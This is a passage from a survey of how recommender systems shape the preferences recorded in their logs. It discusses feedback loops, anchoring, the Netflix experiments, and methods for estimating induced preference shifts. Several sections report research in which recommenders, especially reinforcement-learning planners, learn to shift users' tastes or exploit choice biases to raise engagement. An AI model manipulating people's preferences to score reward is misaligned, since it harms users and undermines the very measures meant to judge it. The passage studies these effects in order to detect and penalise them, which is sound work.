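This simplifies to 2x² − x − 3 = 0. The positive solution is x = 1.5, so θ is about 0.41, half the earlier estimate. Stronger promotion of news lowers it further:

| Two-news sessions offered | Weight on news that fits the log |
|---|---|
| As often as the others | 0.83 |
| Twice as often | 0.41 |
| Four times as often | 0 |
| Eight times as often | −0.39 |

A user who averages 1.5 news items per session in the log may like news, be indifferent to it or be trying to avoid it. The analyst can't tell which without a record of what the system offered.

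### Retraining on its own recommendations

The calculation so far has taken the system's choices as given, but in practice they depend on users' earlier responses, which depended on earlier recommendations. Chaney and colleagues simulated this feedback loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user consumed one item they hadn't consumed before.

The simulated users knew on average 98% of an item's value to them in advance, but they favoured items near the top of the list. Each user chose the item with the highest score, calculated as its known value multiplied by n^(−0.8), where n is its position. An item in tenth place therefore needed more than six times the known value of the item in first place to be chosen over it. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew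 everyone's true values. They trained each recommender either a single time halfway through the simulation or at every step after the tenth.

To measure how similar users' behaviour became, they paired each user with the one the system considered most similar and calculated the overlap in what they consumed, as a share of all the items either had consumed. They then compared this overlap with the same pair's overlap under the ideal system. After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal level for every recommender except the random one, and it kept growing without a matching gain in value to users.

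Two people's logs can therefore converge while their tastes remain just as different. The paper's title refers to a decrease in utility, and users who got less value than under the ideal system did tend to be those whose behaviour had converged most. This is a correlation across users, though, and unusual tastes might explain it by making people both harder to serve and easier to pull towards the majority.

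The loop matters especially for systems that infer one person's tastes from another's. Suppose two people like drama, but one loves horror and the other loves comedy. If the system first learns that they like drama, it shows both of them more drama, and their logs soon look identical. It never shows either of them horror or comedy, so neither log contains evidence that their tastes differ. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a similar toy case, in which a recommender caught in a feedback loop wrongly infers that two users share preferences. Random recommendations would prevent this but would serve users poorly, so the paper proposes estimating how recommendations affect ratings and accounting for that effect.

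In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data could make users' behaviour both less uniform and more valuable to them, though they left a full study for later. They also warn that testing on a log favours algorithms like the one that produced it. MovieLens, for instance, recommends films by collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from those of others, so new methods of that type will probably look good on its data. They say platforms should at least record which recommender was running when each response occurred.

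### Subtracting the recommender from the ratings

Many old datasets have no such record, only a table of who gave what rating to which item. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to recover users' true ratings from that table alone. They acknowledge that this is impossible without strong assumptions, since any rating could come from either the user or the system. They make five:

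- The recommender works from similarities between items, and the observed ratings are the true ones plus those that users gave after accepting its suggestions.
- A single probability can stand in for the unknown record of who accepted which suggestion.
- The recommender leaves each user's average rating and the overall size of each item's ratings roughly unchanged.
- Each further round of recommendations has a smaller effect, by a constant factor α between 0 and 1.
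- The total effect is limited enough for the sum over all rounds to be finite.

The method then breaks the table into separate patterns of taste, such as liking horror and disliking romance, each with a strength called its singular value. If a pattern's true strength is s, the loop raises it to

s + αs³ + α²s⁵ + … = s / (1 − αs²)

With α = 1, a weak pattern of strength 0.5 grows to 0.67 and a strong one of 0.9 grows to 4.7. The strong pattern is therefore about 7 times the weak one in the data, up from 1.8 times in the true ratings. To undo this, the analyst solves the equation for s in every pattern and rebuilds the table from those values.

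Sinha and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users and 100 items, with a recommender that differed somewhat from their model, and report that it was very successful at picking out which ratings followed a recommendation. With real data they had no such list to check against. Instead they calculated the share of ratings that the recommender seemed to have affected, and asked whether the results made sense:

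| Dataset | What is known about the source | Share of ratings apparently affected |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes) | No recommender | 4–5% |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | No recommender of this type | 11% |
| MusicLab, download counts displayed | Visitors saw what was popular | 15% |
| Fine Foods | Reviews of food | 12% |
| BeerAdvocate | Reviews of beer | 22% |
| Netflix | Recommender in use | 27% |
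| MovieLens, three datasets | Recommender in use | 28–38% |

The order of the scores is roughly as expected, but their values can't be taken literally. The method attributes 11% of ratings on a music site to a recommender, even though the site had no recommender of the kind the method models and hid its download counts. Sinha and colleagues were surprised by the high scores for alcohol, and suggest that drinkers may judge by shared features such as a wine's age. If so, shared tastes can look like a recommender's influence. They also infer from Netflix's lower score that its recommender matched users' tastes better than MovieLens's did, but the score would also be lower if users ignored Netflix's recommender more often.

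A more specific check compared the first and second seasons of television series, on the assumption that people need a recommendation more for the first. The first season had the higher score in 31 of 40 series in the Netflix data, which supports using the method as a rough detector of influence. Neither this check nor the scores test whether the corrected ratings match what users would have given without the recommender. Sinha and colleagues call the table of true ratings a "convenient fiction".

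### The number beside the film

A system can also distort a rating by showing the user a predicted one. For *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues had people rate films they had rated before. The new ratings were highly consistent with the old ones when no prediction was shown, but moved toward the prediction when there was one. The researchers warned that opinions influenced in this way might be less useful for making recommendations to others.

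Their participants were rating from memory, and someone who half remembers a film might reasonably take the prediction as a hint. Later experiments ruled out that explanation by collecting ratings immediately after people watched or read something. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* describes the result as anchoring, the tendency of judgements to shift towards a number seen beforehand. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) conclude from such research in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that displayed recommendations can distort the ratings people give after consuming an item, and so contaminate what the system learns next.

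Suppose a user would rate a film 3, but the system displays a prediction of 4, and the user's rating moves a quarter of the way towards it, to 3.25. The prediction was wrong by 1 but appears wrong by only 0.75, so the system seems more accurate than it is. The system also uses the inflated 3.25 to estimate similar users' ratings.

If the platform knew how strong the pull was, it could undo it. It can't learn this from an ordinary log, where high predictions mostly go to people who like the film anyway. But it could add half a star to the displayed prediction for some randomly chosen users and subtract half a star for others. With a pull of one quarter, the two groups' ratings would differ by 0.25 on average, and the user's own rating would be

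(3.25 − 0.25 × 4) / 0.75 = 3

This works only if displayed predictions shift everyone's ratings by about the same amount, and it requires the platform to show people predictions it knows to be wrong. A simpler remedy is to ask for the rating before displaying any number. Adomavicius and colleagues study a third option, changing how the interface displays predicted ratings.

A displayed prediction may change how much people enjoy an item or only how they rate it. Some people may enjoy a film just as much as they would have without the prediction, but be unsure whether "quite good" means 3 stars or 4 and use the prediction to choose. In that case only the record is wrong, and the correction above recovers the true rating. Others may enjoy a joke more because they expect it to be funny. Their higher rating is then accurate, and subtracting the prediction's effect would introduce an error. Adomavicius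 and colleagues note that recommendations influence economic behaviour as well as ratings, which uncertainty about the scale alone wouldn't explain. But people who spend more on a highly rated item they haven't tried may just be using the rating as evidence of its quality.

Researchers could separate these cases by tracking what people do later. If participants who saw an inflated prediction for a series watch more of it the next week than other participants, when no prediction is shown, something other than their use of the scale has changed. If they watch about the same amount, the prediction probably affected only the number they wrote down.

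### Experiments at Netflix

The most direct evidence on how the system shapes a log comes from changing the system at random. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers, which ran from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other group received every update Netflix released during the period. All six researchers worked for Netflix at the time.

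| Outcome | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations on a few titles | −5.7% |
| Concentration of viewing on a few titles | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Number of different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Positive "thumbs" ratings | +0.57% |

Netflix assigned people at random, so the two groups had the same tastes on average when the experiment began. The updates then shifted the second group's recommendations from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, and its viewing shifted the same way. Someone who treated viewing as a record of tastes would conclude that the second group liked hits slightly less.

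The differences are small, but they come from only two months of routine updates to a mature system. The experiment doesn't show what people would watch without a recommender or estimate their tastes apart from the recommendations. The evidence on whether people liked what they watched is mixed. They finished more titles and rated more titles positively, but the share of titles they rated positively fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people tried titles they would otherwise have passed over. Allowing for this, the researchers can't tell whether the newly played titles suited people better or worse.

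Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, do try to separate taste from recommendation. They fitted a logit model to the viewing of about 2 million American subscribers over 35 days, with roughly 7,000 titles to choose from. On each day, the utility of a title to a user is

taste + recommendation bonus + random element

and watching nothing has a utility of 0 apart from its own random element. The model calculates the taste term from everything the user has watched before. The bonus applies only if the title is on the user's home page, and it depends on the title and on how prominent its position is.

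Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to want them, so a simple comparison of viewing with and without a recommendation would mistake the effect of taste for an effect of the recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues assume that, among users and titles that look the same to the recommender, chance determines which titles appear, partly because the system deliberately explores. This again assumes no hidden causes, but the assumption is more plausible here than usual because the researchers have the same information as the system that chose the titles.

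The researchers also tested the model against a separate experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix randomly showed some categories of title more and others less for five weeks. They measured how much of the lost viewing went to other titles and how much to not watching at all. These measurements had a correlation of 0.86 with the model's predictions, which used only the control group's data. When the researchers fitted the model to data from part of the randomised experiment, the estimated recommendation bonuses were similar.

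Because the model separates taste from bonus, it can estimate what people would do under another recommender. Random recommendations would reduce the chance that a user watches anything on a given day by 16%, recommending the same popular titles to everyone would reduce it by 12%, and using a method typical of ten years earlier would reduce it by 4%.

Zielnicki and colleagues also ask why people who see a title recommended are so much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. They divide the gap into three parts:

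- 51.3% is selection: the recommended title went to people who would have been more likely to watch it anyway.
- 6.8% is exposure: the effect that recommending the title would have on an average user.
- 41.9% is targeting: the additional effect on the people to whom Netflix actually recommended it.

Recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it. Exposure still accounts for only a small share of the gap, because the whole gap is nearly 30 times an average user's chance of watching the title unprompted.

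An analyst who attributed the whole gap to taste would therefore overstate the difference in taste by about a factor of two, measured in viewing probability. But the effect of targeting also depends partly on taste. In the model, everyone gets the same bonus for a given title and position, so people respond differently only because their tastes and alternatives differ. Suppose a recommendation triples the odds of watching. The probability rises from 1% to 3% for a user with initial odds of 1 to 100, and from 9% to 23% for a user with initial odds of 1 to 10. The second increase is about seven times as large because that user was already closer to watching. This model can't be used to detect whether some people are more suggestible than others.

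The experimental test concerns how large groups switch between titles, so it doesn't show that the taste term is right for any one person. The researchers also don't claim to measure how much viewers benefit, since a bonus could mean that the recommendation told people something useful or only caught their attention.

Earlier recommendations also affect the taste term. If Netflix had put crime dramas at the top of someone's page for a year, the bonus would account for the effect of today's placement. But the model would still treat the year's viewing as evidence that the person likes crime dramas, even if they would have chosen something else from a neutral page.

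## Can one estimate the preferences a person would have had without the system?

Suppose a system puts crime dramas at the top of a viewer's home page for a year. To find out whether this gave the viewer a taste for them, an analyst would have to compare the viewer with the same person after a year of other recommendations. No log contains that comparison, so the analyst has to estimate the preferences the person would have now if a baseline policy, rather than the deployed one, had chosen their recommendations. The difference between these counterfactual preferences and the person's actual ones is the change in taste that the system caused, called the induced preference shift.

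The size of the shift depends on the baseline. Suppose we measure a viewer's taste for crime dramas from 0 to 1. It starts the year at 0.5, and each month it moves a tenth of the way towards the share of crime dramas among the recommendations. If that share is 90%, the taste reaches 0.79 by the end of the year. If the recommendations had been a random sample of a catalogue in which 30% of titles are crime dramas, the taste would have fallen to 0.36. The system has therefore raised it by 0.29 compared with where it started, or by 0.43 compared with where random recommendations would have left it.

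This viewer's log might show that the taste grew, but not why. The taste might have grown anyway, because the viewer had started reading crime novels. To learn how recommendations change tastes, the analyst needs logs from people who saw different recommendations, ideally assigned at random.

### Learning how tastes change

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes two ways researchers have modelled changing tastes. Some borrow a rule from psychology or from research on how opinions spread, as in the invented example about crime dramas. Others learn the rule from data. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) takes the second approach to predict, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change people's preferences.

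Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at step t as a vector u_t and each item as a vector x of the same length, so the item's value to the user is u_t · x. At every step the system shows a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The slate can then change the user's internal state, which includes the preferences and anything else that affects later behaviour, such as what the user expects to see next. Carroll and colleagues assume that users choose according to the logit formula, but they do not assume that they know how the internal state changes.

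A neural network reads the slates and choices so far and produces a belief about the user's next preferences, that is, a probability for each possible u. The choice model turns this belief into a prediction:

P(x | slate, history) = Σ P(x | slate, u) · P(u | history)

The sum runs over the possible preferences. Training adjusts the network to make the user's actual choices more likely, so the training data need not include anyone's preferences.

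For example, suppose the network gives a 70% probability that a viewer values a crime drama at 1 more than a comedy, and a 30% probability that the viewer values it at 1 less. If a page shows one of each and β = 1, the predicted chance of choosing the crime drama is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or about 59%. If the viewer chooses it, training shifts the belief towards a preference for the crime drama. But a network that put all its probability on a difference of 0.37 would also predict 59%. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several beliefs can lead to the same choices, so the correct one cannot be identified. They report that this caused no trouble in their experiments, where they restricted the network to beliefs of a particular mathematical shape.

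Once trained, the network can simulate a policy that nobody has deployed:

1. Give the network a user's history and obtain a belief about the next preferences.
2. Let the new policy choose a slate.
3. Draw a choice from the predicted probabilities.
4. Add the slate and the choice to the history, and return to step 1.
5. Repeat the whole simulation many times and average the results.

This predicts what would happen to existing users if the platform switched policies today. It is harder to estimate what the viewer who has watched a year of crime dramas would prefer if a different policy had been in place from the beginning. For this, Carroll and colleagues train one network to infer a user's initial preferences from later behaviour, and another to simulate forward from those preferences. The method doesn't recover the rest of the user's initial internal state, so it loses some information.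 In their tests, these estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts for existing users.

### Initial and natural preferences

Estimating a preference shift doesn't settle whether it is bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful, which avoids having to define bad ones. They then measure how far a policy moves people's preferences away from these safe shifts.

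Their first safe shift is no shift, so the baseline is the user's initial preferences, u₀. They call this very crude, since people change their minds for many reasons. The second baseline is the user's natural preferences, ideally those a person would develop with direct access to all content, the ability to take it all in and full control over how their preferences evolve. Since no such person exists, the researchers instead use the preferences a user would develop with a random recommender.

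To compare a policy with a baseline, they take the items that users choose under the policy and value them twice:

D = Σ E[u_t · x_t − u_t^safe · x_t]

The first term is the chosen item's value under the user's preferences at step t, and the second is its value under the baseline preferences for the same step. A viewer whose tastes have changed completely still adds nothing to D if the chosen items would have been worth just as much under the old tastes.

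A recommender can also learn to keep D small. Carroll and colleagues subtract a multiple of D for each baseline from the usual objective, which is the total value of chosen items under current preferences. With a multiple of one third for each baseline, the terms combine into

⅓ · Σ E[u_t · x_t + u₀ · x_t + u_t^random · x_t]

In the version they tested, the recommender has to satisfy three equally weighted sets of preferences: the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.

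### A simulated test

Carroll and colleagues simulated users because checking the estimates requires knowing the users' preferences. They represented items and preferences as directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if its direction matches the user's preference and −1 if it is opposite. Users started with preferences near 130°.

The researchers adapted the rule for changing tastes from a 2021 economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people choose their preferences partly for convenience. A simulated user expects the next slate to look like the most common items on the current one, and tends to move towards preferences that such a slate would satisfy. They also made users choose more consistently when their preferences were near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°. Consistent users more often pick items that suit them, so a recommender that plans ahead benefits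 from moving users to 270°. With random recommendations, most users drifted towards 80° instead.

The log contained 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, three quarters of which were used for training. The network estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rule for how tastes change. It also reproduced the average drift of 1,000 users under random recommendations, a policy similar but not identical to those that generated the log.

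Carroll and colleagues then trained four recommenders. Two were myopic, considering only the next choice, and two planned ahead with reinforcement learning. One of each kind had the penalty for departing from safe shifts. The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, according to each set of preferences:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
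|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender without a penalty ranks first by current preferences and last by both baselines. Adding the penalty moves it to last by current preferences and first by both baselines. For example, a user who has moved from 130° to 270° values an item at 270° at 1, which a platform that measured only engagement would record as an excellent match. The same item is worth −0.77 under the user's initial preferences and −0.98 under preferences that have drifted naturally to 80°.

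In the last row, D is negative for the initial baseline because the chosen items were worth 5.28 under users' preferences at the time and 6.21 under their initial preferences. The recommender got credit for serving preferences that users no longer fully held. Since D can be negative, it isn't a true distance and can't be read as how much a person's tastes changed.

Carroll and colleagues use the sum of the three columns as a stand-in for true value, which is 6.33 for the planning recommender without the penalty and 16.05 with it. Part of this gain is guaranteed because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. The gain shows that the optimisation worked, but the choice of which preferences to add up must still be justified separately.

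A platform would have to calculate these scores from estimated preferences. When the researchers did so, the penalised recommender still scored higher, with a sum of 14.87 against 8.91. But the learned model overestimated the value of the other recommender's items under natural preferences, at 2.05 instead of the true −1.09. An auditor using the model would have ranked the two policies correctly but wrongly concluded that the worse one served people's natural preferences at all.

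### From simulated users to real ones

The researchers also tested what happens when the assumed choice model is wrong. When they gave the network incorrect values of the consistency parameter β, its estimates remained close to those of the exact calculation, though larger errors in β made them worse. Models with a more accurate β also predicted held-out choices better, so an analyst could use prediction errors to improve the choice model.

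An error in β is among the less harmful ones, though, because in the logit formula it changes how strongly choices cluster around a user's favourite direction but not the direction itself. The strategic user described earlier, who ignores comedies to keep them off the page, makes choices that point in the wrong direction. If a new policy removed the reason to ignore comedies, the user would start clicking on them, and the network's estimates would show a change in taste that never happened. Prediction errors might not reveal the mistake, because a wrongly inferred preference for horror can still predict the old clicks well.

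Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming a choice model is close to necessary. Methods exist for learning the choice model and the changes in preferences together, but the standard one requires that the changes follow a linear rule and that the analyst know how many numbers describe the user's internal state. They add that they assume only the choice model, while earlier studies of preference shifts assumed the whole process by which preferences change.

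The simulated log was also unusually informative. According to the paper's appendix, half the trajectories came from a policy that picked each slate at random from a set of types, and the other half from a policy that showed the full mix of content 80% of the time and a random type otherwise. Neither policy responded to what the user had done. On a real platform, people who already like crime dramas, or are beginning to, see more of them. The network could then wrongly attribute the growing taste to the recommendations. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs, produced by many different policies, would contain enough variety. That variety helps only if the policies differ for reasons unrelated to users' tastes, as they do in an A/B test.

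A random feed influences people too. In the crime drama example, natural preferences fall from 0.5 to 0.36 because 30% of the catalogue is crime drama. If studios raised that share to 50%, natural preferences would stay at 0.5, and the estimated effect of the recommender would drop from 0.43 to 0.29 without any change in the recommender or the viewer. Studios may well be making more crime dramas because the recommender promotes them, in which case the baseline already includes some of the influence it is meant to exclude.

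Carroll and colleagues reply that random slates at least remove the recommender's agency, since a random policy has no goal. But their ideal also gave users full knowledge and control, and a random slate provides neither. Someone who wants to explore jazz is worse off with random songs than with a search box. A simulated user must also choose something from every slate, whereas a real person shown random videos might close the app and develop no tastes there.

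Another objection is that the penalty also applies to good changes. If recommendations lead someone who has only ever heard pop to love jazz, the jazz they now choose scores poorly by both baselines. The researchers accept this limitation. They intend the list of safe shifts to be cautious, consider a large departure from it a reason to investigate, and note that preventing all change would be a mistake. But a recommender trained on the penalty avoids beneficial shifts just as it avoids harmful ones.

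The largest gap is that no real person took part. Carroll and colleagues say they deliberately chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real tastes probably change in more complicated ways. They suggest checking whether the model predicts behaviour in real data. This test would be useful if the model had to predict choices under a policy absent from its training data, but it would not show which of several possible sets of preferences produced those choices.

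Language models offer more lifelike simulated users, but they don't close this gap. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated film viewers scrolled through recommendations of only action and horror films, and rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. They came to rate those two genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages, and generally rated very different genres lower. The paper takes this as a sign that its agents can replicate the exposure effect, a tendency to like what one has seen repeatedly, and calls for further validation. A language model may have learned from its training text that people behave this way, so we can't use its ratings to measure how strongly a feed changes human tastes.

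### Benchmarks for manipulation

Simulations can still help compare algorithms. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, ask whether newer recommenders get more clicks because they understand people better or because they exploit weaknesses in how people choose. Their framework, Mirror, first shows each simulated user every item, one at a time, and records a score. These scores serve as the user's initial preferences, because nothing else on the page can affect them and no recommender has yet influenced the user. The recommender then trains on and interacts with the simulated users. Afterwards, the researchers calculate a Manipulation Score, which draws on the initial preferences, and a Preference Shift, which measures how far those preferences have moved.

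They ran four experiments, two with users who followed hand-written rules and two with users modelled on data. In the experiments where users chose from a list, they compared algorithms that score each item separately with algorithms that account for how the items look together. The second type got more clicks, but a smaller proportion of those clicks went to items the user had originally favoured. In one case, the algorithm exploited comparison bias, a tendency to choose an item after seeing similar but worse ones in the same list. In the experiments with a continuous sequence of recommendations, algorithms that used recent behaviour changed users' preferences more.

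Placing a good item next to a bad one can win a click without changing the user's taste. This is one of the presentation effects covered earlier, and it disappears when the user sees the item alone. A shift in preferences persists even then, so scoring each item separately is a sensible way to tell the two apart.

The researchers explain manipulation intuitively as an increase in clicks with a smaller proportion on favourites. By this standard, an algorithm can look manipulative while giving people more of what they wanted. Suppose a user clicks on five items, including four favourites, and a new algorithm raises this to nine items, including six favourites. The proportion falls from 80% to 67%, but the user has found two more favourites and two more other items that may have been pleasant discoveries.

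The journal version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), treats data collection as a separate stage of the framework and reports that algorithms with more powerful models are more sensitive to how the data is collected. When the training log came from a more manipulative recommender, the new recommender also tended to be more manipulative. An engineer who learns preferences from such a log may therefore pass on a shift that an earlier system caused, even if the new system has no incentive to shift users' tastes.

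Mirror uses initial preferences as its baseline, so it would attribute changes to the recommender even if they would have happened anyway. The procedure would also be hard to carry out with people, because nobody can rate a whole catalogue, and trying to would change a person's tastes.

### Leaving some users out

A platform can observe a baseline directly with a holdout group, a randomly chosen set of users who don't get the new recommender. Because assignment is random, the group's later average preferences estimate what everyone else's would have been without it. The control group in the 60-day Netflix experiment went without two months of updates but still received recommendations.

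The two groups see different pages, so comparing what they watch is not enough. The platform could end the experiment by showing both groups the same page. Suppose that after a year, 60% of the main group choose a crime drama over a comedy on that page, compared with 45% of the holdout group. The log-odds are 0.41 and −0.20, so if β is 1, the recommender has raised the relative value of crime dramas by about 0.6. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.06. This estimate still depends on the logit formula, and the earlier warning about pooling people with different tastes still applies.

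This comparison requires no theory of how tastes change, but it gives only an average, so it can't show whether the recommender shifted everyone a little or a few people a lot. An estimate for one person again needs a model, which could learn from the holdout group how tastes developed in people with similar early histories.

The two groups also need to remain comparable. If the holdout group's recommendations are worse, some of its members will leave, and those who stay may be the ones with the strongest tastes. Members of the group also talk to friends who use the main system and watch shows that studios made with that system in mind. Someone who joins the group after ten years on the platform has already been influenced by it for ten years. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lists short observation windows and platform policies among the limits of experiments on real users, and describes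 simulations as the way to explore counterfactuals, though they rely on assumptions that may not hold outside them. Independent researchers also see only a biased fraction of the data that the system uses, an obstacle that *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) encountered when looking for preference manipulation by Amazon's book recommender.

A difference in behaviour can outlast an experiment without reflecting a difference in taste. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, engagement remained higher after a temporary campaign ended. The paper attributes this largely to the recommender's own learning, partly because the mix of categories in people's feeds had changed. An analyst who looked only at behaviour could have concluded that the campaign had changed people's preferences. Giving everyone the same page at the end of an experiment avoids this mistake.

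### Four weeks without Facebook

Some experiments remove the whole service. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had a randomly selected group deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These participants spent less time online overall and more on other activities, including watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported higher well-being.

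The results from after the four weeks are the most relevant to estimating preferences. People who had been off Facebook used it much less afterwards, and the reduction persisted. They also valued it less. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much consumers benefit from Facebook.

An analyst would therefore have estimated a higher value for Facebook from people's behaviour before the experiment than from the same people's behaviour after a month away. Several explanations are possible. Using Facebook may have created part of the desire to use it, which would make the earlier figure an induced preference. The break may instead have taught people that they enjoyed the alternatives more than they expected, in which case the earlier figure would reflect a mistake about a stable preference. Or people may have lost a habit they never much valued, which raises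 the question of self-control.

Deactivation is a flawed baseline for a recommender. People lost access to groups and event pages along with the feed, so the experiment can't isolate the ranking algorithm's effect. A month away from Facebook also doesn't give people the preferences they would have had if they had never joined. And the experiment measures how much people want the service, but we can infer little from that about which posts they would have liked without it.

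### Which preferences should count as true?

The difficulty described so far comes from limited evidence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that part of it would remain even if an analyst knew every preference a person could have and exactly how each action would change those preferences.

The model extends the Markov decision process by letting the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. The model defines influence by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. The natural evolution of the reward is the set of paths that θ could follow under this policy, with their probabilities. A system influences the person if it changes those probabilities.

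In their main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a user named Bob. Each showing is worth −100 under his original preferences. The first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one is worth +100 to him. If each step is valued by his preferences at the time, the system gets the highest total over three or more steps by converting him. Complete information about Bob wouldn't remove the disagreement between his original preferences, under which the system should never show him the content, and his new ones, under which it always should.

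A method that uses only the numbers cannot identify which of Bob's preferences are legitimate. His original preferences seem to be the true ones when the content is about conspiracies. If it were piano practice instead, which Bob dislikes until he has done some and then loves, the numbers would be the same, but many people would side with his later preferences. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, where a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

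They compare eight objectives that a system might pursue. Each requires the analyst to estimate something different:

| Objective | Preferences to estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step with the system | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
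| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock the person into old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have at each step under inaction | Gives up on improvements that the system could bring |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those with the system and under inaction, which must evolve alike | May leave the system little it can do |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has at the present step | Doesn't rule out influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
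| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

A recommender trained for long-term engagement optimizes something close to the first objective. The 2022 method's natural baseline corresponds to the fourth objective, except that it uses a random recommender instead of inaction.

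Estimating natural preferences correctly doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he never pursues it if left alone. A system that serves this ambition would urge him to start writing, and he would then find that he hates being a poet. The system would keep pushing him anyway, because it evaluates his life by the preferences he had before it intervened, or would still have if it hadn't.

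ParetoUD, one of the paper's proposals, is meant to avoid choosing a baseline. A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that can't be improved under one set of preferences without making it worse under another. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because any conspiracy content is worse than nothing under his original preferences.

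Looking for agreement is useful even where the full test is too strict. In the 2022 simulation, the myopic recommender scored higher with the penalty than without it by current, initial and natural preferences, so a designer choosing between those two versions wouldn't need to decide which preferences were true. The designer would need to decide that when choosing between the two planning recommenders, because the unpenalised one scored higher by current preferences but lower by initial and natural ones.

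Inaction is hard to define for a feed, since a video service that recommends nothing must still put something on the screen. Carroll and colleagues concede that the inaction policy is difficult to pin down in practice, but they find it useful for theory and say that designers should be especially careful about influence where they can't specify this policy. When working with logs, it is safest to report the baseline with the estimate. Researchers can use a random feed to test a claim that the system raised a taste by 0.43 compared with random recommendations, but they can't test a claim that it distorted the person's true taste by 0.43.

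### Preferences that people make or choose

All of these baselines assume that a definite set of preferences exists to be recovered. The 2022 paper lists the assumption of fixed preferences among its method's limitations and cites Ariely and Norton's 2008 article *How actions create—not just reveal—preferences*. If choosing a song makes a person like it more, part of the taste that an analyst infers from the choice didn't exist before the choice.

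One can still estimate counterfactual preferences in that case, but there may no longer be a single answer. Suppose listeners start out indifferent between jazz and folk and come to prefer whichever they hear first, valuing it at 1 and the other at 0. Random recommendations would turn half of them into jazz fans and half into folk fans. Their natural preferences would average 0.5 for each genre, although no listener would ever have that taste. A recommender that plays jazz first creates a jazz fan, whose choices score higher under current preferences than under natural ones. The measure D then shows a shift of 0.5 per song, even though the listener would have come to prefer one genre by chance anyway. The analyst should report the range of preferences that the baseline could have produced, because the average would hide it.

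The remaining candidate is the set of preferences the person would choose to have. People have preferences about their own preferences, which philosophers call meta-preferences. For example, someone may hope to learn to enjoy jazz, or dread becoming a person who watches crime dramas every night. The 2024 model can represent these wishes only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that a reward function can also assign a value to a change from one reward function to another.

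The analyst must therefore estimate how much the person would welcome or resent each change in taste, as well as the value of each item. Clicks are poor evidence of how people feel about such changes, because people choose between items and are rarely offered a choice between future tastes. A listener who plays jazz every evening may be trying to acquire the taste or may already have it. A platform could ask people, or let them select a feed meant to develop a particular interest, but the answers would depend on when it asked. Bob would refuse to become a conspiracy theorist before the change, but afterwards he would want the system to keep showing him the content that made him one.

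## Can considered preferences be separated from impulse, with or without asking people?

Considered preferences are what a person endorses on reflection. They can differ from behaviour even when the system has changed nobody's tastes and nobody is trying to steer it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by behaviour refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right. The paper's model assumes that the platform's only goal is its users' happiness, so any harm comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed.

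### Two selves and one feed

The model splits the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to each item as it comes, and a reflective self, which plans ahead. As long as the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. The time an item takes would be worth W elsewhere. Two probabilities govern a session:

- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
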